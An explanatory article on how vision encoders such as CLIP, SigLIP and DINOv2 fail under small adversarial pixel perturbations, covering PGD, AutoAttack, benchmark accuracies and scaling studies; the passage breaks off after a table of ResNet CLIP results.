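# Adversarial fragility of CLIP and other web-scale pretrained vision encoders

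## What is a web-scale vision encoder, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that other software can use in place of the pixels. Images of similar things get nearby embeddings, so a fairly simple program can use them to sort photographs, search them or help describe them. Since 2021, several groups have trained such encoders on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

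An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model make a mistake. CLIP recognises objects in many kinds of unfamiliar pictures, but perturbations too small for a person to notice can reduce its accuracy to nearly zero.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both so that the vectors for matching images and texts point in similar directions. OpenAI collected about 400 million image-text pairs to train it. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to balance the dataset. Nobody sorted the images into classes, so the only supervision is the text that came with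 each image.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity: scale both vectors to length 1 and take their dot product, which gives 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Training proceeds in batches. Suppose a batch holds only three pairs, and the two encoders currently give these (invented) similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.18 | 0.15 |
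| Photo of the soup | 0.14 | **0.28** | 0.16 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.17 | 0.15 | **0.29** |

The diagonal holds the true pairs. CLIP's contrastive loss is low when each diagonal entry is well above the rest of its row and the rest of its column. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, give a compact formula for it. With $u_i$ for the scaled embedding of image $i$, $v_i$ for that of its caption and $|\mathcal{B}|$ for the number of pairs in the batch, the loss is

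$$-\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is a softmax along a row and gives the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$, while the second is a softmax down a column and gives the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The factor $t$ is the inverse of a temperature and controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. CLIP learns $t$ along with the weights, starting from about 14.3 (a temperature of 0.07), and OpenAI capped $t$ at 100.

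For the dog photo at $t = 14.3$, the three exponentials along the row are about 72.7, 13.1 and 8.5. The correct caption therefore gets a probability of 0.77, whose negative logarithm is 0.26. Down the column, the correct photo gets 0.80, which gives 0.23. The dog pair contributes the average of the two, about 0.245, and the loss is the mean over all three pairs. Gradient descent then changes the weights of both encoders so that the dog pair's similarity of 0.30 rises and the other similarities in its row and column fall.

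OpenAI trained CLIP in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and the training treated the other 32,767 captions as wrong for each image. Some of those captions would have fitted the image, since a batch that large is bound to include, for example, more than one photo of a dog. Zhai and colleagues describe the assumption that unpaired images and texts are unrelated as "usually noisy and imperfect". The loss formula also has no term for how far an embedding may move when the pixels change slightly.

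### Zero-shot classification

Once the two encoders share a space, CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody trained it to tell apart. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and embeds these texts once. An image then gets the class whose text has the most similar embedding. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the rule, for an image encoder $\phi$, a text encoder $\psi$ and class texts $t_1, \dots, t_K$, as

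$$\underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$$

This is called zero-shot classification. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

Multiplying the similarities by the learned $t$ and applying a softmax turns them into probabilities. If a photo scores 0.27 for "dog", 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.19 for "toaster", then at $t = 100$ "dog" gets 88% and "wolf" 12%. Without scaling, the split would be 34%, 34% and 32%. The winner is the same because multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change their order. Some papers leave the temperature $t$ out of their formulas for that reason or for brevity. The 88% for "dog" comes from a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity, so an attacker who raises the score for "wolf" relative to "dog" by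 slightly more than that changes the prediction to "wolf".

### Other encoders

Comparing CLIP with related and competing encoders helps show which part of the training matters for robustness. SigLIP, from Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the two encoders but replaces the softmax with a pairwise sigmoid loss, which classifies every combination of image and text in the batch separately as a match or not. The batch of three above would give nine combinations, three of them matches. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning and image-only objectives.

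Self-supervised encoders train without text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. In DINO, a "student" network is given one crop of an image and trained to match the output of a "teacher" network given another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student, and used far more training images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method up further, to 6.7 billion parameters. The masked autoencoder (MAE), introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), has a simpler task, which is to reconstruct the missing pixels after 75% of an image's patches are hidden. The oldest kind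 of encoder in these comparisons is the supervised ImageNet classifier, which learns from human labels to choose among 1,000 fixed classes.

| Encoder | Learns from | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | images and class labels | 1.28 million images | *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* |
| DINO | images only | ImageNet, without labels | Caron and colleagues |
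| MAE | images only | ImageNet, without labels | He and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | images only | 142 million images, selected with the help of curated datasets | Oquab and colleagues |
| CLIP | images and captions | 400 million pairs | *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* |
| DINOv3 | images only | about 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion, plus smaller datasets | Siméoni and colleagues |
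| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 10 billion images with 12 billion texts | Tschannen and colleagues |

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Most open replications train on LAION-400M or LAION-5B, public collections of 400 million and 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and they allow comparisons across data sizes that OpenAI's models do not. DINO, DINOv2 and MAE have no text encoder, so they cannot classify images zero-shot. Researchers usually fit a small linear classifier to their frozen embeddings, and an attack on such a system has to pass through both the encoder and the classifier.

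### What an attack computes

Training lowers a loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this in the form that most later work uses. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

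$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

For zero-shot CLIP, $L$ is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour channel of any pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The images within budget form the ℓ∞ ball around $x$, which is a high-dimensional cube. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

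Nobody knows how to solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for projection back into the ball:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\right)$$

Here is one such update for four channel values on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step of 2. The attack began at a random point inside the ball and has already taken several steps, so three of the four current values differ from the originals.

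| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 254 |
| Current value | 124 | 62 | 198 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.031 | −0.0004 | +0.007 | +0.015 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| After a step of 2 | 126 | 60 | 200 | 256 |
| Allowed range | 116–124 | 60–68 | 196–204 | 250–255 |
| After projection | **124** | **60** | **200** | **255** |

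The gradient gives, for each channel, the direction in which the loss rises. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so channel B moves as far as channel A although B's gradient is nearly eighty times smaller. This is the right choice when the budget limits each channel separately, because moving a channel that helps only a little doesn't reduce how far the others can move. To a first approximation, the step raises the loss by $\alpha$ times the sum of all the absolute gradients, and with 150,528 terms even tiny ones add up. Projection then cuts A back to the edge of its budget and D back to the brightest value that a pixel can have. C is back at its starting value because its gradient has changed direction since the attack began. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats the process.

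The fast gradient sign method is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. The number of PGD steps varies between papers. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares defenses for CLIP under ten steps at a budget of 1/255, while other evaluations use a hundred or more steps.

### What the budgets look like

A budget of 1/255 allows each channel to move by one step of an 8-bit colour scale, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. A mid-grey of 128 may become 127 or 129. At 4/255, which Schlarmann and colleagues call standard for ImageNet, it may take any value from 124 to 132, a shift of at most 1.6% of the scale. At 8/255 the limit is 3.1%. Someone who flips between the original and an image perturbed at 8/255 can sometimes see a faint grain on smooth areas such as sky or skin, though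 the same change is usually hard to see on foliage or gravel.

Papers commonly call all such changes imperceptible. Schlarmann and colleagues use the word for attacks at 4/255, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes the budget as what keeps a manipulation imperceptible. This is assumed rather than tested on viewers. The assumption is hard to doubt at 1/255, but whether it holds at 8/255 depends on the picture, the screen and whether the viewer has the original for comparison. The ℓ∞ ball also only roughly matches what people notice. Most people can't see a one-pixel sideways shift of a whole photograph, yet the shifted image falls far outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues adopted the ball as a workable choice and called for better notions of perceptual similarity.

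### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD uses gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. Such attacks are realistic for web-scale encoders because OpenAI, Google and Meta have published the weights of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hoping it also works on the target. In a query-based attack, which needs no surrogate, the attacker sends many altered images to the target system, observes how the output changes and keeps the alterations that help.

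A model can look much safer against one of these attackers than another. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it raises the loss for the true class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong answer, and it works by lowering the loss for the class or text the attacker has chosen. Encoders can also be attacked without labels or class texts, by maximising $\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2$, the distance between the embeddings of the perturbed and original images. Any system that relies on the embedding then receives a corrupted input, whatever its task.

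### Robust accuracy and its limits

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has searched the ball around each image, within a stated budget. Images that the model misclassifies before any attack count as failures in both.

Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD finds a successful perturbation for 600 of those 700. Measured robust accuracy is then 10%. Anyone can confirm the 600 failures by running the model on the perturbed images. For the other 100, the ball may still contain a successful perturbation that PGD missed. Better attacks can only lower the measured figure. If a second attack succeeds on 40 of the 100, it drops to 6%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which is the share of images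 for which no successful perturbation exists.

How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can fail in practice. One cause is its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction in which to change the image. On one CIFAR-10 defense, the gradient had vanished for almost every channel value, and PGD was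 ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions. CLIP multiplies its scores by a learned factor, so attacks on it could run into the same problem.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if it survives them all.

- The first is a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
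- The second is the same method with a different loss. It divides the gap between the scores of the true class and a rival class by another difference between scores, so that rescaling the model's output has no effect.
- FAB, the third, is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack is query-based. It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image, and so still works where gradients are useless.

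Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Because AutoAttack runs the same way against every model, reliably measuring the robust accuracy of an unusual defense may also require an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defense. Certified defenses provide a lower bound on robust accuracy through a proof that no perturbation within some radius can change the answer. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged these not yet competitive with the best uncertified defenses at larger perturbation budgets.

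## How badly does CLIP fail under perturbations no one can see?

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can bring its accuracy close to zero by changing each pixel's colour channels by at most one level on the 8-bit scale. Xing and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets, including ImageNet and narrower collections of aircraft and satellite images. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.5% on unaltered images to 2.7% after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, and to 0.09% with a budget of 4/255.

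| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 101 | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 96.4% | 11.0% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 256 | 81.7% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 87.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 85.1% | 0.7% |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 2 | 52.0% | 0.1% |
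| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 100 | 20.1% | 0.0% |

The PCAM task has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. CLIP does hardly better than that on unaltered slides, and under attack it gets almost every slide wrong. The perturbation steers the embedding towards the wrong answer. If it only destroyed the information in the embedding, accuracy would fall to the level of guessing and no further.

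An image keeps its correct label as long as the true class scores above every other class, so robustness depends on how large that lead is on each image. Having fewer classes should help, because the closest competing class is usually further behind with ten classes than with a thousand. STL10 fits that pattern, but the number of classes can't fully explain the results. CIFAR10 also has ten classes, nine of them the same as STL10's, yet almost no images keep their correct label there, while Caltech101 has ten times as many classes and does better than either. CIFAR10's images are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred once enlarged to CLIP's input size, which probably shrinks the lead. OxfordPets has clear images, but the competing classes are other breeds of cat and dog. Caltech101's classes, which include accordions, pagodas and starfish, have little in common.

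### How narrow the lead is

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the text for its true class and 0.24 to the text for the closest rival. With CLIP's scaling factor at its maximum of 100, the scores become 28 and 24. Leaving the other classes aside, the true class gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.982$$

An attack reverses the order of the two similarities if it lowers the first and raises the second by slightly more than 0.02 each. If it lowers the first from 0.28 to 0.255 and raises the second from 0.24 to 0.265, CLIP gives the wrong class a probability of 73%.

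The embedding itself doesn't have to move far either. If the two class texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each other (an invented but plausible figure), the smallest rotation of the image embedding that produces a tie is

$$\arcsin\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{2-2\cdot 0.8}}\approx 3.6^\circ$$

A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 channel values. If changing each value by one colour step reduces the same lead of 0.04 by an average of 0.00000027, the changes together cancel the lead.

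An attack pushes every channel in the harmful direction, but about half of the changes in random noise help the true class, so most of the effect cancels. If every channel mattered equally, changing each by one step in a random direction would typically shift the lead by only about 0.0001, nearly 400 times less than the attack. An experiment by Xing and colleagues supports this. They added random noise of up to 4/255 to unaltered images, four times as large as the computed changes that ruin CLIP's accuracy. Average accuracy was 61.6%, practically the same as without noise, though it fell by four points on CIFAR10 and rose by eleven on the satellite images of EuroSAT.

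### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

Accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't show how much of the budget the attack needed. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest successful perturbation, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. One of their attacks, DeepFool, treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, moves the image just far enough to reach the nearest boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

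They ran the same test on supervised ImageNet classifiers with matching architectures: convolutional networks (ResNets) and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a grid of patches. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the patch width in pixels. The table gives the median distance, followed by the equivalent in 8-bit colour steps in brackets.

| Architecture | CLIP | Supervised on ImageNet |
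|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0002 (0.05 steps) | 0.0020 (0.51 steps) |
| ResNet101 | 0.0003 (0.08 steps) | 0.0022 (0.56 steps) |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0008 (0.20 steps) | 0.0049 (1.25 steps) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0009 (0.23 steps) | 0.0040 (1.02 steps) |

The conversion multiplies by 255, which assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper's budget of 8/255 implies that scale, as do its largest distances, which reach nearly 0.9 for attacks that transfer badly.

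On these images, fooling CLIP takes a perturbation four to ten times smaller than fooling its supervised counterpart. Some of that gap may come from images the models misclassify even without an attack. The supervised ViT-B/16 gets 16% of ImageNet wrong, and CLIP's version 33%. If those images count as a distance of zero, as is common, CLIP has about twice as many zeros lowering its median.

The supervised models also had the advantage of training on labelled images of these classes. On CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the supervised models' features, the results are mixed. CLIP's ResNet50 has a slightly larger median distance than the supervised one (0.0002 against 0.0001), and the two ViT-B/16 models are close (0.0020 against 0.0026). CLIP is far behind only for ViT-B/32 (0.0020 against 0.0106). Supervised training does not make a model robust, however.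 At 8/255 on ImageNet, an iterated attack reduces the supervised ViT-B/16 to 0.7% accuracy and CLIP to 0%.

Changing the class texts made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that improve CLIP's classification, the median for ViT-B/16 went from 0.0009 to 0.0010. They conclude that the image representation matters far more than the wording.

### What rounding does to changes below one step

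An ordinary image file cannot store a change of 0.23 colour steps. If the attack moves a channel from 128 to 128.23, saving the image returns it to 128, and a perturbation made only of such changes disappears. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), which analysed 35 attack methods and tested 20 open-source tools, describes how this conversion can change the label a model gives an adversarial image and make the attack fail.

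Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already run into this problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They noted that rounding pixel values to whole numbers rarely matters for a perturbation of 10% of the pixel range, but their own changes were small enough that rounding could weaken the attack. They therefore rounded every image before counting an attack as successful. When rounding had weakened an attack, they repaired it with a greedy search over whole-number pixel values, changing one at a time.

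Rounding pixel values to steps of 1/255 gives CLIP little protection, because an attacker can change fewer channels by a larger amount. Each channel contributes roughly its change times its gradient, so moving the 23% of channels with the largest gradients (about 34,600) by one full step achieves at least as much as moving every channel by 0.23 steps, and an image file can store full-step changes. The PGD results at 1/255 are much closer to this case than the DeepFool results are, because PGD tends to push channels to the edge of the budget, which at 1/255 is exactly one step away.

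A median of 0.23 steps is a good measure of how sensitive CLIP is, but it isn't the size of an attack that someone could post on a website.

### When weak attacks made CLIP look robust

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) viewed CLIP more favourably in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*. They wanted to use it as one of several models to check the labels of altered test images, so they compared it with XCiT-L12, a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial perturbations. CLIP appeared more robust than XCiT-L12 in what they call "quick experiments" with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

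FGSM normally takes a single step, but Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 steps towards a chosen wrong class. CLIP's probability for the true class fell from 67% to 18%, while the wrong class rose from 0.5% to 33%. For XCiT-L12, the true class fell from 74% to 13% and the wrong class rose from 7% to 52%. The wrong class had overtaken the true one in both models by the last step, though CLIP took longer and had started with a much lower probability for the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the attack eventually changes CLIP's decision to the target. Their figures describe how quickly the probabilities moved rather than accuracy within a fixed budget.

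The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because they tested the same models at the same budget of 8/255 with both single-step FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats smaller steps much as PGD does.

| CLIP model and dataset | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50x16, CIFAR-10 | 62.8% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 0% |
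| ResNet50x16, ImageNet | 14.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 6.7% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM alone overstates the robustness of CLIP's largest ResNet in this comparison, which keeps most of its accuracy at 8/255. FGSM moves the image eight colour steps in a single jump, about a hundred times DeepFool's median distance of 0.0003 for this model, and the gradient at the original image is a poor guide that far away. Shorter jumps work better. When Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest successful FGSM perturbation, the median was about 0.001, or a quarter of a colour step. BIM, which takes smaller steps, reduced accuracy to 0% in twelve iterations.

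Even an iterative attack can give an unreliable measurement of robustness. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the supervised ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under BIM. DeepFool reduced the same model's accuracy to 0%, with a median distance of 0.0026, which shows that BIM had missed adversarial images that existed.

### Stronger attacks

AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four methods. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two, with 100 iterations each, against the standard CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model that many vision-language systems use. At 2/255, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0%. Its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%, and only a dataset of sketches stayed above 0.0%, at 0.1%. The other two methods could not have lowered the zeros.

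In the test on ViT-L/14, a budget of two colour steps also reduced accuracy to 0.0% on STL10 and the Caltech objects, which had held up best in the test by Xing and colleagues. Xing and colleagues also found higher accuracy on these datasets in a second test at 1/255, using an attack devised by Carlini and Wagner. They measured 20.9% on Caltech101 and 12.2% on STL10, against 1.5% on ImageNet. The true class seems to have a larger lead over other classes on such images.

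*LORE* (2025), which proposes a way of fine-tuning vision encoders for robustness, also describes the base CLIP model's robustness as negligible. AutoAttack results are much harder to find for undefended encoders released in 2025 or 2026, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, so the failure is best documented for the models OpenAI trained in 2021.

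## Do more data and larger models make these encoders harder to fool?

Larger encoders trained on more images are more robust to visible changes, such as shifted colours or shapes drawn over the object. Scale has helped far less against an attacker who has the model's weights. CLIP models with about a billion parameters still fall to 0.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

Researchers use "robustness" for the ability to handle both visible and imperceptible changes to an image, and they often call tests of either kind adversarial attacks. Readers can therefore easily mistake a result about visible changes for one about imperceptible changes.

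### A study of 36 models

The broadest comparison comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 models, among them twelve CLIP models, four versions of SigLIP and SigLIP 2, four sizes of DINOv2 and nine supervised classifiers. The training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images by their count. Each model had to name the ImageNet class of pictures in six categories:

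- Random colour changes affect the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of the whole image.
- Circle masks are semi-transparent patterns laid over the image at four opacities.
- Polygon masks are grids of nested shapes, with varying numbers of sides and rows.
- Transplanted objects appear on a black background or on one of two noise patterns.
- ImageNet-C contains 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five severities.
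- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

The measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated its rate from accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They averaged the rates within each category and then took the mean of the six averages.

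With $N$ for the number of training images, the line that best fits the 36 results is

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = -3.16\,\log_{10}N + 55.53$$

For 400 million images, the size of OpenAI's training set for CLIP, the logarithm is 8.60 and the fit gives 28.3%. For 2 billion it gives 26.1%, so five times as much data lowers the rate by 2.2 points. A fall of ten points takes about 1,500 times as many images. Solving for a success rate of 10% gives

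$$N = 10^{(55.53-10)/3.16}\approx 10^{14.4}$$

or roughly 260 trillion images, more than ten thousand times the largest training set in the study.

That number depends heavily on which models are fitted together. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines for models trained on web-crawled datasets and on other datasets. Both lines are steeper than the joint one, falling about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in dataset size, but the web-crawled models do six to seven points worse at the same dataset size. Because web-crawled datasets are also the largest, pooling the two groups flattens the slope. The line for web-crawled data reaches 10% at about 42 trillion images, and the line for the other datasets reaches it at about 1.4 trillion.

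DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%, with far less data. It was trained on 142 million images, and the pooled fit gives 29.8% for a dataset of that size. Two SigLIP models nearly matched it after training on WebLI, Google's collection of web images. The study lists WebLI at 22 billion images, apparently by adding its 12 billion texts to its 10 billion images. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 10 and 22 billion is small, about one percentage point of attack success.

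Results vary more among models trained with the same method than the averages differ between methods. Contrastive models such as CLIP and SigLIP average 27.9%, self-supervised models 28.4% and supervised models 34.3%. No supervised model was trained on more than 14 million images, so the gap of about six points may have more to do with data than with labels.

### Data or model size?

In a separate fit against the number of parameters, attack success falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase. The fit against dataset size gives about the same fall over the entire range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. However, larger models are usually trained on more data (the correlation in this collection is 0.59), so each single-variable fit includes some of the other variable's effect.

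Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, with $P$ for the number of parameters:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = -0.46\,\log_{10}N - 12.53\,\log_{10}P + 137.67$$

In this fit, ten times as much data lowers the rate by only half a point, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points. Before fitting, they rotated the two variables with principal component analysis to make their contributions separable. But a linear model that keeps both components gives the same answer with or without the rotation, so this step can't separate the effects of variables that grow together. That requires models that differ in only one of the two variables.

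The study's four DINOv2 models all learned from the same 142 million images, and attack success falls as they get larger. The study also compares two versions of BEiTv2, a self-supervised model, that have 86 million parameters each but differ in training data. Attack success was 25.4% for the version trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 20.1% for the version also fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection, for a total of about 14 million images.

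The CLIP models also include two similar models that differ in the amount of training data. MetaCLIP, an open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's data selection, has one version trained on 400 million image-text pairs and another trained on 2.5 billion, both with the ViT-L/14 architecture. The table gives attack success rates for both versions, for a CLIP model that Apple trained on the heavily filtered DFN-2B dataset, and for EVA-02, which was trained on parts of two public datasets.

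| Test | MetaCLIP, 400 million | MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | DFN, 2 billion | EVA-02, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue shift | 16.1% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Circle mask, faintest | 23.2% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| Circle mask, most opaque | 83.0% | 77.3% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 51.6% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 29.6% |
| Mean of the six categories | 27.1% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 18.5% |

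The larger MetaCLIP dataset lowers the mean by 2.8 points. The data-only fit predicts a drop of 2.5 points for that increase in data, and the joint fit predicts 0.4. For BEiTv2, the mean falls by 5.3 points, compared with predictions of 3.4 and 0.5. The joint fit therefore probably understates the effect of more data on a model of fixed size. Two pairs are weak evidence, but Zimmerli and colleagues also report that within a CLIP architecture, the models trained on more data were almost always more robust. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that scale without quality control offers "minimal benefits".

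The choice of data can matter more than the amount. EVA-02 and the DFN model had equally large training sets, yet their means are 5.5 points apart. Some of that gap may come from the network, because EVA-02 uses a modified transformer that was pretrained on images before its CLIP training. Oddly, the DFN model handles faint circle masks better than either MetaCLIP model but opaque ones worse than both. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that Apple's filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but nobody has tested this.

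Most CLIP models do worse than the data trend, though the four in the table do slightly or much better. The shortfall is largest for ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP architecture in the study. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute it to the poor quality of image-text pairs from the web, but the setup of the comparison may contribute. CLIP had to classify zero-shot from class names, whereas the supervised models had trained on labelled ImageNet images, and DINO and MAE were given a classification layer trained on those images. The parameter counts for CLIP also include the text encoder, so ViT-B/32 is listed at 151 million parameters as a CLIP model but 88 million as a supervised classifier. This difference alone makes CLIP look about three points worse relative to the size trend.

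### Why visible changes are a poor guide to imperceptible ones

The masks, colour shifts and corruptions follow fixed recipes that don't depend on the model being tested. None of the six categories involves a search for the model's weak points, and Zimmerli and colleagues used no gradients. This matters a great deal for CLIP because, in the experiment by Xing and colleagues, it withstood random noise but not changes of the same size computed to fool it.

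The study also sets no limit on how much a pixel's value may change. The most opaque circle mask replaces more than half of the original colour wherever it covers the image. In a ten-class task, six people classified images under one of the polygon masks and stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity. CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell from 99.3% to 69.1% on the same task when the mask was half opaque. This is a weakness, since people can still recognise images that the model misclassifies, but anyone would notice the masks.

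A low attack success rate in these tests therefore doesn't rule out complete failure under PGD. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy at 2/255 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the 36 models. Zimmerli and colleagues leave testing whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks to future work.

### White-box attacks on larger CLIP models

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four of OpenAI's convolutional CLIP models, all trained on the same 400 million pairs. ResNet50x4 and ResNet50x16 use roughly four and sixteen times the computation of ResNet50 and take larger images. The table below lists the smallest perturbations found by DeepFool, with the equivalent in colour steps in brackets. NES is a query-based attack that estimates the gradient from changes in the model's output. The last three columns give accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

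| CLIP model | Clean accuracy | Median smallest perturbation | NES | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59.9% | 0.0002 (0.05) | 30.5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 62.3% | 0.0003 (0.08) | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| ResNet50x4 | 66.3% | 0.0003 (0.08) | 37.6% | 12.2% | 0% |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.7% | 0.0005 (0.13) | 49.0% | 14.6% | 0% |

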